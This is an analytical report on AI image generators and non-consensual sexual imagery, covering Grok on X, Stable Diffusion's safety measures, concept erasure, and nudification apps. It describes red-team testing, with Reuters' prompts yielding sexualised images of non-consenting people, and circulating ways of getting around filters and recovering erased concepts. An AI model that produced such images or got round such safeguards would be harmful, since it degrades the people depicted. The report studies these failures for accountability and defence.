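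X was in a much better position to estimate how many requests lacked the consent of the person pictured. It had the text of each request made to Grok's public account and could see who had posted the original photograph. Consent is unlikely when one user asks Grok to undress a person in another user's photograph, so a simple search for such requests would have produced a usable estimate within hours.

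The counts also cover only what Grok's account posted on X. They leave out pictures that users made privately in the separate Grok app or on Grok.com, so all three studies understate Grok's total output.

Outsiders need access to X's data even to study public posts. The Times got its totals from Tweet Binder, an analytics company. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual sexual images. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over data it had collected from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Anyone repeating these counts monthly for several years would have to plan for losing access at any time.

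### The limit to paying users

On January 9 (January 8 according to the Times), X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. Payment also gives a company more information about who is making a request, which might deter some abusers.

But the restriction limited who could make requests without changing which requests were allowed. According to Futurism's running timeline (2026), subscribers could still have Grok undress strangers in images, while the website went on producing more extreme pictures for free. This partial rollback reduced the harm quickly, because shrinking the group of users takes little engineering work, but it left the unsafe behaviour in place for everyone who still had access.

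Malaysia and Indonesia went further, imposing bans on January 11. Indonesia has since lifted its ban, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). A national ban keeps people in the country from using the service, but it can't stop users elsewhere from making pictures of them. Its main effect is probably commercial pressure. X announced a broader restriction three days after the bans, but authorities in the United States, Europe and Asia were also threatening action by then, so it is hard to say how much the bans contributed.

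### The January 14 block

X then said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reports that this applied to all users, including subscribers. X also announced geoblocks, which switch a function off based on the user's location. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that these would stop users from generating pictures of real people in revealing clothing in places where such pictures are illegal. X's safety team repeated that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The Record noted that Musk had repeatedly mocked complaints about the images.

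The rules were hard to follow because, as Gizmodo points out, they differed depending on whether a user tagged Grok's account or opened the Grok tab inside X. The geoblocks depend on the location of the person making the picture, so they don't protect a woman in a country with a strict law from a user in a country without one.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images on the public account showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in the group's first sample to less than 10% in a sample from January 13 and 14. Limiting the feature to subscribers would reduce the number of images, but there is no obvious reason it would cut the share so much, which suggests that a filter was at work. X made its announcement on the evening of January 14, so it had probably switched the filter on some time before. The filter was unlikely to bring the share to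 zero, because some pictures of people in swimwear are harmless.

The filter was also narrow. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Engadget reported that inventive wording could get around the safeguards and that Grok still undressed men. X may have built the filter around certain garments and around women, which would explain these gaps. A rule against altering a stranger's clothing at all would have covered all these cases, but it would also have refused people who wanted to try on a jacket.

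### Nine reporters and 98 prompts

While the public account improved, Reuters tested the chatbot itself. Nine reporters, six men and three women, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. For each request, they invented a story in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results.

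| | January 14–16 | January 27–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised image produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |
| No such image | 10 | 14 |

In 31 of the first 45 cases where Grok complied, the reporters had told it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One London reporter uploaded a photograph of a male colleague, described him as shy, and asked for a picture of him in a bikini to share around the office as a joke. After Grok made it, the reporter said the man had been abused as a child and asked for a more outrageous pose, and Grok made two more pictures.

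The lower rate in the second round may not reflect an improvement. The Independent notes that Reuters could not tell whether it came from a change in the model or policy, or from randomness. If Grok's behaviour had stayed the same, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten. xAI did not answer detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

The 24 unsuccessful prompts are also weak evidence of a working safeguard. Only seven produced a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no answer, returned a generic error, or drew a different, apparently invented person. Filters may have blocked some of these requests without showing a message, but other failures may have been ordinary faults that would disappear on a second try.

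The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This comparison is the best evidence that the failure was avoidable, because other companies had already solved the same problem with similar technology, although the test covered only an easy version of it. The prompts said that the subject had not consented, which makes them easier for a text filter to catch, and most abusers have no reason to mention consent. A rival that refused all of these prompts might still comply with a request that simply asks to put someone in a swimsuit, so the test does not measure how often those systems catch abuse that is less obvious from the prompt.

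Reuters did not ask for nudity or sexual acts, but AI Forensics found in January that the Grok app and website could produce full nudity and sexual acts, in pictures far more explicit than those from the account on X. On January 19 the group was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people who appeared to be minors, and it passed them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that reports illegal content. Indicator cites a similar finding from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, about sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with the app.

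So the restrictions improved the publicly visible part of Grok much more than the rest. That has some value, since a picture posted on X can humiliate someone in front of a large audience within minutes. But a user can download a picture from the app and post it anywhere, and the victim may not find out where it came from.

### Pictures that stayed online

Blocking new requests doesn't remove images that already exist. On January 15, the Center for Countering Digital Hate rechecked the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and found 29 still public in posts on X, Holyrood reports. If the sample is typical, about 6,700 such images were still up a week after the Center's study period ended. The count doesn't show whether X took down the other 72 or users deleted them as the scandal grew.

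According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center found that some images remained accessible at their direct web addresses after the posts had disappeared. A social network stores an image file separately from the post that displays it, so anyone who saved the file's address can still open and share it. The platform has to delete the file as well, which is simple once someone has decided that the picture is illegal.

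### From April to November

In April, after an NBC report that people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok, X's safety account replied that its rules strictly prohibited them. In June, WIRED found dozens of images and videos of celebrities and of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the US Congress, on Grok.com. Some videos showed women in little clothing, held in a giant man's fist. After WIRED contacted the companies, the explicit material it had found was no longer available, and X removed posts that linked to it, according to WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026).

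These pictures showed some of the most recognisable women in the world, and the company could have searched its own website for them with ordinary face-matching software. It removed them only after a journalist called, which suggests that it was doing little routine checking of what it hosted. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users had learned to replace direct requests with veiled descriptions. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

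WIRED's findings cannot show whether the problem had grown or shrunk since January. Its reporters searched for bad examples, so they had no rate to compare with Reuters' 82% and 67%. Sending Reuters' 98 prompts again in June would have produced one and taken a few days.

InternetUA reports that, at about the same time, Canada's privacy commissioner reached the preliminary view that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in proper protection from the start. The commissioner had also not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked, according to the same report. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X continues to host CSAM content* that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok was still generating banned content.

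In May SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns both X and xAI, told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for pending legal claims, including some connected with Grok. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX on November 23.

### Who is to blame?

The company's account has stayed much the same since January. In July xAI sued a man who it says used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). In November X responded to the two states with a statement quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In it, X described the people who made such material as "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and said it had acted promptly to tighten them.

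The states, by contrast, allege that the company removed standard safeguards on purpose, because sexual content would attract users to a chatbot that was behind its rivals. Virginia's complaint calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". No court has ruled on these claims.

Reuters' test counts against X's version, at least for January, because the reporters usually got the pictures they asked for without circumventing anything. They asked in plain English and often explained that the picture would hurt someone. X's version fits the summer better, when a filter did exist and users were trading veiled wordings to get past it. As for whether X acted promptly, sixteen days passed between the surge of December 29 and the announcement of the block. Over the first eleven, users made an average of more than a quarter of a million sexualised images a day, according to the Center.

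The promise in the November statement is also narrower than it seems. It describes protections against "explicit" images of minors and real people. A picture of a shy colleague in a bikini is humiliating but may not be explicit, so Grok could keep that promise and still fail every one of Reuters' prompts.

Suing users one at a time is far too slow to deal with hundreds of thousands of images a day, but it has some merit. Someone who deliberately makes sexual images of a child is responsible for doing so whatever the software allows, and a lawsuit may deter others.

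### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on them, take proportionate measures to prevent that, and quickly remove any illegal content they learn of. It treats intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material as priority illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from the platform or to make internet providers block it.

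Nine months later, on October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content and said it would not, for now, pursue X's separate duties to children (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that accounts without a confirmed adult age could, in certain circumstances, see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken its duties to children and may return to them.

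This is the only change to X that Ofcom credits to its investigation so far, and Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that started the case. Ofcom is still gathering evidence on the illegal images. If it decides there are reasonable grounds to find a breach, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it can reach a final decision and impose any fine. Ofcom promised an update before the end of 2026, and the case was still open in early December.

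Ofcom's investigation is slow partly because a regulator that can fine a company a tenth of its revenue has to give it a fair hearing, though narrowing the case should make it quicker. Ofcom also has a harder task than the researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who could count every photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear. It has to deal with illegal images and judge whether X's precautions against them were adequate. A process that takes most of a year can't contain a surge that lasts eleven days, so it can only change what companies do before the next one.

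The investigation also covers only X. It does not cover pictures made in the Grok app and sent by private message on another service, although AI Forensics found the more explicit material in the app.

### Three risk reports without Grok

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on January 26, under the Digital Services Act. The Act gives very large online platforms extra duties to look for and reduce serious risks that their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. They must also publish a report on this work each year. These duties are meant to make platforms consider dangers before they cause harm, and to leave a record that regulators and the public can check.

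X had published three such reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, even though X had built the chatbot into the platform. The reports did cover child sexual abuse material in general. One called it a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that X had the risk under control and rated the spread of such content a "low risk item". To protect minors, the reports mostly discussed checking users' ages and controlling children's access to X. That approach treats children as possible viewers of harmful pictures and does nothing for a child who has never used X but whose school photograph someone else uploads.

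Whether X broke the law by leaving Grok out depends on whether Grok counts as part of the platform. The Act covers a platform's own service and its related systems, but X could argue that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that all three variants of Grok are always either part of X's service or a related system. This conclusion is easiest to accept for the public account, which takes requests from X users and posts the answers on X, and harder to accept for the separate app, which people can use without opening X.

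A yearly report could have covered the risk of undressing even though the one-click editor did not exist until late December 2025. Grok Imagine and its spicy mode were older, and a team that had asked how people might misuse them would have thought of undressing very early. Article 34 of the Act also requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Letting any user alter any stranger's photograph in public seems a clear example.

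Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave out integrated services at will. Otherwise, a company can meet the duty on paper while omitting its most dangerous product. Vergnolle also doubts that new rules, such as the EU ban on nudification tools that took effect in the first week of December 2026, will achieve much if regulators do not enforce existing ones. The Commission's case against X was still undecided that week, more than ten months after it began.

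## Stable Diffusion: safeguards in a model anyone can download

X could change what Grok did for every user at once because Grok runs on the company's computers. Stability AI, a British company, gave up that power on August 22, 2022, when it published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on their own computers. Twelve days earlier, it had announced a controlled release for researchers. The model came with a filter against explicit pictures, but the developers had added it just three days before the public release, as Rando, Paleka and colleagues report in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

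### Seventeen prohibited concepts

The filter, known as the safety checker, works on the finished picture and not on the prompt. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called vectors, so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar vectors. The checker computes the picture's vector $v$ and compares it with 17 stored vectors, each of which stands for a prohibited concept. If

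$$\frac{v\cdot u_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert} > \tau_i$$

for any stored vector $u_i$, the software shows a black rectangle instead of the picture. The left side is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that concept. Three further vectors stand for depictions of children. When a picture is close to one of them, the checker lowers its thresholds and blocks more readily.

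The developers published the vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words for 15 of the 17 vectors exactly and for the other two almost exactly, and all 17 were sexual. The checker therefore ignored violence and gore, even when the victim was a child. It also did nothing to stop realistic pictures of real people, such as a fake photograph of a politician under arrest. It could not distinguish a nude picture of a neighbour from one of an invented person, because it compared pictures with concepts, not faces.

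The safety checker also blocked some harmless pictures, which gave ordinary users an innocent reason to turn it off. When Rando and colleagues asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden or "a man". In a larger collection described in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022), the checker blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76% of the total, including some for the term "System Clock". *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) describes the checker as good enough to warn users but rejects it for the paper's own measurements because of its high false positive rate.

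Users could run the generator without the safety checker because the checker is a separate program that runs after the generator has finished, and on a home computer the user controls both. The model's documentation, in Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, says that the "intended use of this model is with the Safety Checker", but Stability AI could not enforce this or count how many people ignored it.

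### The same switch at a hosting company

Some companies run open-weight models on their own computers for paying customers. These companies see every request, so they could make the safety checker compulsory. One of them, Replicate, keeps the checker on when people use its website to run SDXL (a later Stable Diffusion model), Flux (a newer open-weight family), or variants of either. Customers who send requests from their own software can turn it off. Replicate allows this because the checker sometimes flags safe pictures and customers may prefer a different checker.

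That is a fair reason for a company that makes anatomy textbooks and has a more accurate filter of its own. But Replicate's page does not require customers to have a replacement filter before they switch off the standard one, and it refers them only to the terms of service. Microsoft approves customers individually before they can turn its filters off entirely. A host could adopt the same rule without changing the model.

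### Filtering the training pictures

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets the safeguards built into them. Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive pictures from the training set would probably prevent unsafe uses much better than any filter on the output. Stability AI tried this by training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images, which took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Gandikota and colleagues gave 4,703 test prompts to versions 1.4 and 2.0 and counted the pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 and version 2.0 produced 417, so the new model reduced the number by only about half. Users also complained that picture quality had suffered.

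LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, shows how hard it is to filter a collection of this size. It is an index of more than 5.8 billion web links to pictures, with their captions. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled it, had filtered it for illegal content before publishing it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published in December 2023 by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that some of the links still led to child sexual abuse material. The team used hash matching to identify more than 1,000 such images and had checked only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023).

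Heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that LAION took the dataset offline and asked people to delete their copies. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, prepared with the Stanford team and two child protection organisations (LAION, 2024). They compared the index with lists of links and image hashes and removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million (404 Media also reports the number removed). Hash lists cover only images that somebody has already identified, so LAION promises only that the new version is free of *known* links.

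Cleaning the index did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing those models where feasible. Runway, which had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). But *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that some months later people were still downloading that version from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, evidently from copies that other users had re-uploaded.

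It is unclear how much those images affected what the models could draw. The Stanford group thought the images probably contributed to harmful output, and stressed that their presence repeats the abuse of real victims (Fortune, 2023). That harm to victims justifies removing the links whatever the effect on output. Researchers can't lawfully run the experiment that would settle how the images affected output, but they can run it with other kinds of unsafe images.

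### What a clean training set achieves

*No Safe Dose*, the controlled experiment with seven training sets, did so. The researchers used 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, and counted a picture as unsafe if it showed, for example, nudity, violence, weapons or self-harm.

| Training pictures | Unsafe pictures among them | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, harmless prompts |
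|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | None | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 (1.2%) | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 (5%) | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 (9.6%) | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 12,100 (1.2%) | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 96,000 (9.6%) | 29.0% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 (1.2%) | 26.0% | 1.4% |

The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training set matters more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 22.8% of the output was unsafe when the set held 8 million pictures and 29.0% when it held 1 million. A developer with a huge collection can therefore benefit from removing most of the unsafe pictures, even if some remain. Filtering also caused no measurable loss of picture quality, which suggests that the complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0 had another cause or came from cruder filtering.

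*No Safe Dose* reports a reduction of about 35% in adversarial risk, but the comparison is between the clean set and one in which the researchers had duplicated unsafe pictures to raise their share to 5%. The original collection was 1.2% unsafe, and cleaning it reduced unsafe output by only a fifth. All of its pictures were also AI-generated. When the researchers trained the model on real photographs from the web, with the unsafe ones removed, 23.1% of its output over the full set of prompts was unsafe, compared with 16.6% for the AI-generated pictures.

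Much of the remaining risk probably comes from a generator's ability to combine things it learned from separate, harmless pictures. The researchers tried a stricter filter that kept a picture only if four different classifiers all labeled it safe, but the rate over all prompts fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Replacing the text encoder, the part that converts the prompt into numbers, with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings helped more, lowering the rate to 9.6%.

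Filtering training data works best against sexual content and nudity, the harm that matters most for images made without consent. How often these appeared in the output depended most strongly on the training data, while hateful images and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures in the original collection but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that those pictures added to unsafe output. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points, so a developer with limited time should filter nudity first.

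The model loses some of this gain when people adapt it. After the researchers trained their cleanest model a little further on attractive, harmless pictures, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, higher than the unfiltered model's rate before the same training. *No Safe Dose* suggests this was because the extra training made the model more capable and realistic in general. People often adapt open-weight models this way, for instance to imitate a style of illustration, and can weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

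### Erasing a concept from the weights

Retraining a model from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every problem that turns up after release. Gandikota and colleagues proposed editing the finished model instead. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of the unwanted concept and no pictures. The aim is a new model that produces a picture $x$ with probability

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

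where $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the original model's probability of producing it and $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability, according to the original model, that it shows the concept $c$. The more clearly a picture shows the concept, the rarer it becomes.

A diffusion model generates pictures by estimating noise, so the researchers turned this aim into a target for the noise estimate:

$$\text{target} = e_{\text{none}} - \eta\,(e_{c} - e_{\text{none}})$$

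Here $e_{\text{none}}$ and $e_c$ are the original model's estimates of the noise in the same half-finished picture, the first with no prompt and the second with the concept, for example "nudity", as the prompt. The difference in brackets is the direction in which the concept pushes the picture during normal generation. The target reverses that direction, with a strength set by $\eta$. The original model stays frozen, while a copy of it learns to output the target whenever it receives the concept as its prompt.

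Suppose one number in the original estimate is 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with the word "nudity", so the word adds 0.2. With $\eta=1$, the edited model learns to output 0.3 when it receives the word, which is 0.2 below the no-prompt value instead of 0.2 above it. Training reduces the squared difference between the edited model's output and this target (*FlowErase-RL*, 2026). Gandikota and colleagues needed just 1,000 small updates.

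The method has two versions. One changes only the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt enter the network, and is suited to removing a named artist's style. The other changes the remaining layers and is suited to removing nudity, which can appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. On the 4,703 test prompts, the second version reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. This was a much larger reduction than Stable Diffusion 2.0 achieved by filtering its training data, and it took a tiny fraction of the computation.

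Erasing one concept also damages others. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used an image classifier to test whether the edited models could still draw each kind. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" reduced recognition of the others to 49.4%, even though objects such as a fish and a petrol pump have little to do with a horn. Erasing "church" had little effect, as the model tended to leave out the crosses but still draw the building.

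Closely related concepts are hard to separate because the target names one concept and contains nothing about its neighbours, a criticism made in *CRCE* (2025). Removing Van Gogh's style through the wider set of layers also removed features of other painters' styles. *All but One* (2023) adds that the method tends to replace the erased concept with something completely unrelated. A developer removing nudity would want to remove every form of sexual exposure but keep swimmers, medical drawings and classical sculpture, and a single word does not express that boundary.

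Gandikota and colleagues believed that their method made weights safe to distribute because users could not get round it. Later researchers have often managed to recover erased concepts, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) criticises existing methods for paying too little attention to whether an erasure lasts. Developers have nonetheless extended the idea to newer designs, including Flux and similar models, as *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes. Autoregressive generators assemble a picture from a fixed set of visual pieces called a codebook, and *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) describes a way to edit those pieces. The method averages the difference between the pieces the model uses for harmful prompts and those it uses for near-identical safe prompts, then removes that average difference from every piece in the codebook.

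### Stopping a picture part-way

Concept erasure relies on comparing the model's response with a prompt and without one, and the same comparison can also be used to detect unsafe content. Many generators already make both calculations at every step, because exaggerating the difference makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the difference inside the network after steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. Their software summarises it with two statistics for each channel of the network, which a linear classifier turns into a score. If the score is too high, generation stops after step 15, before there is a picture to show.

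They trained a separate classifier for each generator and each type of harm, using 144 examples of the harm and 256 harmless ones. Averaged over five generators, the classifiers caught 94.5% of unsafe prompts with a false positive rate of 5%. They beat six other methods in 37 of 40 comparisons. The lowest detection rate was 78.4%, for one collection of adversarial nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On 1,600 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, the classifiers wrongly stopped 5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with version 3.5.

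A false positive rate of 5% is too high for this check to block requests by itself. On the hypothetical service with 1,000 abusive requests in a million, it would stop about 945 of them but also almost 50,000 legitimate requests, so fewer than 2 in 100 of its blocks would be correct. It would be more useful as one of several layers, since it uses different evidence from filters that check words or finished pictures.

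Li and colleagues also emphasise speed, because stopping early saves between 61% and 72% of the time it takes to generate a picture. But if only one request in a thousand is abusive, stopping nearly all the abusive ones early saves less than 0.1% of the service's computing. The method also doesn't protect a downloaded model, because it leaves the generator unchanged and a home user can run the generator without it, as with the 2022 safety checker.

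### Models made to imitate real people

Uploading a photograph is one way to make a generator depict a private person. Before editing models became common, people more often trained a small add-on for an open-weight model. Most of these add-ons are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), sets of extra parameters that leave the original weights unchanged. Some creators said they had needed only 20 pictures of the person. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted how many such variants were available to download.

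A study of Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, found 34,439 variants that creators had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of about 2,000 variants imitating real people that were examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some of the people labeled celebrities were barely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

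These figures measure how available the variants were, not how often people abused them. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and the download counts don't show what users made. About 14.5% of the variants were tagged "sexy" but only 0.2% were tagged "nude", perhaps because an explicit label would have broken the site's rules. On the other hand, one download can produce any number of pictures, and the count leaves out everything that people kept to themselves or exchanged privately.

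Hugging Face, one of the two main sites, prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, but seemed to act mainly on complaints. Civitai, the other, prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit the models that could make them, so a creator could comply by advertising such a model with an innocuous portrait. In their closer study, Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 variants that imitated real people on Hugging Face and nearly 1,900 on Civitai. Civitai's rule against photorealistic depictions of minors worked better, and the researchers found no model there designed to make them.

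Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025. These companies had leverage over the site rather than the creators, who had received only about $1,500 in total tips for these models. The Oxford count ended five months before the ban, so it provides only a baseline for measuring the ban's effect. A new count would have to include other sites, because anyone who had already downloaded a model could upload it elsewhere.

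Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active creators, which might slow the supply. One user had uploaded 975 variants, but that is less than 3% of the total. About 1,400 people had each uploaded two or more, so a site would have to ban hundreds of accounts to make much difference.

### How developers release open models now

Developers of recent open-weight models do more to prevent misuse before release than Stability AI did in 2022. Microsoft filtered the training data for Mage-Flow, and Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, combined filtering with training the model not to produce abusive pictures. According to Replicate, Flux still comes with a separate safety checker, a removable filter that is now one of several safeguards.

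*No Safe Dose* also tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, using its mostly adversarial prompts. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat, which fits the view that developers filter sexual content and pay less attention to the rest. Newer models follow prompts more faithfully and draw more realistically, which also makes them better at producing harmful pictures on request, so the rise does not prove that developers have become careless. The flat rate for nudity may even reflect considerable effort.

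### Should developers publish the weights?

Openness has helped safety research. Because the checker's code was public, Rando and colleagues could discover that it ignored violence, while outsiders have to take OpenAI's description of its filters largely on trust. Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public too. Companies that train on private collections may have the same problem without outsiders knowing. Concept erasure and early interception also require access to a model's internals.

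Open weights also protect privacy, since no company or reviewer sees what people make on their own computers. They let a small firm build a product without depending on a rival's prices and rules. Most of what people build appears to be harmless. Of the 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux that Hawkins and colleagues labelled, about 16% were meant to imitate real people or had names that advertised sexual content. The true share is probably higher, since some creators hide what their variants are for.

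The main objection is that nobody can recall a published model. X could restrict Grok within days, however reluctantly, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still getting millions of monthly downloads after one of its developers had withdrawn it. The people harmed also have no say in the release and gain little from it. Thiel told reporters that training on an entire scrape of the web "should have been confined to a research operation".

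The Oxford figures are evidence against one argument supporters can make, that another release adds little harm because the old models are already available. Uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, and by December 44% of new Flux LoRAs on the site imitated real people. The site's general growth may explain part of the rise, but a better model seems to have attracted people whom the older ones had not satisfied.

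Research does not always need a public release. *No Safe Dose* gives other researchers access to its models on request, which preserves most of the scientific benefit. This does little for privacy or competition, which depend on ordinary people and companies having the weights. A developer who wants those benefits can first offer a new model as a hosted service for several months, see how people misuse it, and retrain it before publishing the weights. Stability AI allowed twelve days between its announcement to researchers and the public release. Rando and colleagues published their findings about the checker in October 2022, less than two months after the public release and too late to influence it.

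## Nudification apps: app stores, takedown duties and the EU ban

Most developers of image generators want to stop their software from undressing people, or at least to appear to be trying, but operators of nudification apps sell this as a service. A customer uploads a photograph, often gets the first picture free and then pays for more, sometimes as little as $1 each. The operators have no reason to install a filter, so containing the harm is up to governments and the businesses that bring the apps customers, process their payments and keep them online.

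### What a nudification site depends on

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, found 181 websites that could turn photographs of real people into nude images or videos. Its *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) puts their audience at more than 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them on the busiest site. This audience includes visitors to face-swap tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, so some of them had innocent reasons for visiting.

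On the ten busiest sites, 52.4% of visits came from people going straight to the address, 25% from search engines, 16.1% from links on other sites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertising. If search engines dropped these sites, they would lose at most a quarter of their visits, and less if people reached them another way. Advertising probably leads to more than 2.7% of visits, since someone who first saw an advertisement may type in the address the next time.

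Search engines also list pages from sites that no longer exist. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites linked to sexual deepfakes and leaked pictures for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. They found live fake pictures of eight women, but most cases were less serious. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that placed links to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. For 26, search engines still listed pages on domains that had gone offline, for instance because the authorities had seized them.

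The sites also rely on large technology companies. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 sites and found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. A site that loses Google sign-in can ask for an email address instead, but one that loses its host has to find another. Losing card payments should be more disruptive, but ISD found that many sites display familiar payment logos to reassure customers and then route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Most Telegram bots that make these images accept Telegram Stars, a currency people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores, so the stores can process money for services they have never listed.

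Closing one web address often achieves little, because a small number of connected operators run many of the sites with shared hosting and branding. There seems to be no published count of how often closed services return under new names. Investigators could count these returns by recording the technical and payment accounts each closed site used and watching for new sites that use them.

### Counting apps in the stores

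Apple and Google have more control over apps than search engines have over websites, because they approve each app before listing it. Both prohibit nudification apps. In November 2025, Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in either store that were specifically for making nude pictures, and concluded that the bans had apparently worked (Offlimits, 2025). Two months later, the Tech Transparency Project, a US research group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026).

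The two results are compatible because the Dutch researchers looked for apps made to undress people, whereas the Americans counted any app that could do it, however its developer advertised it. One of these was DreamFace, which Google rated as suitable from age 13 and Apple from age 9, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. A reviewer who reads only an app's description will miss this kind of app. To detect it, the store has to upload a test photograph and ask for the prohibited picture.

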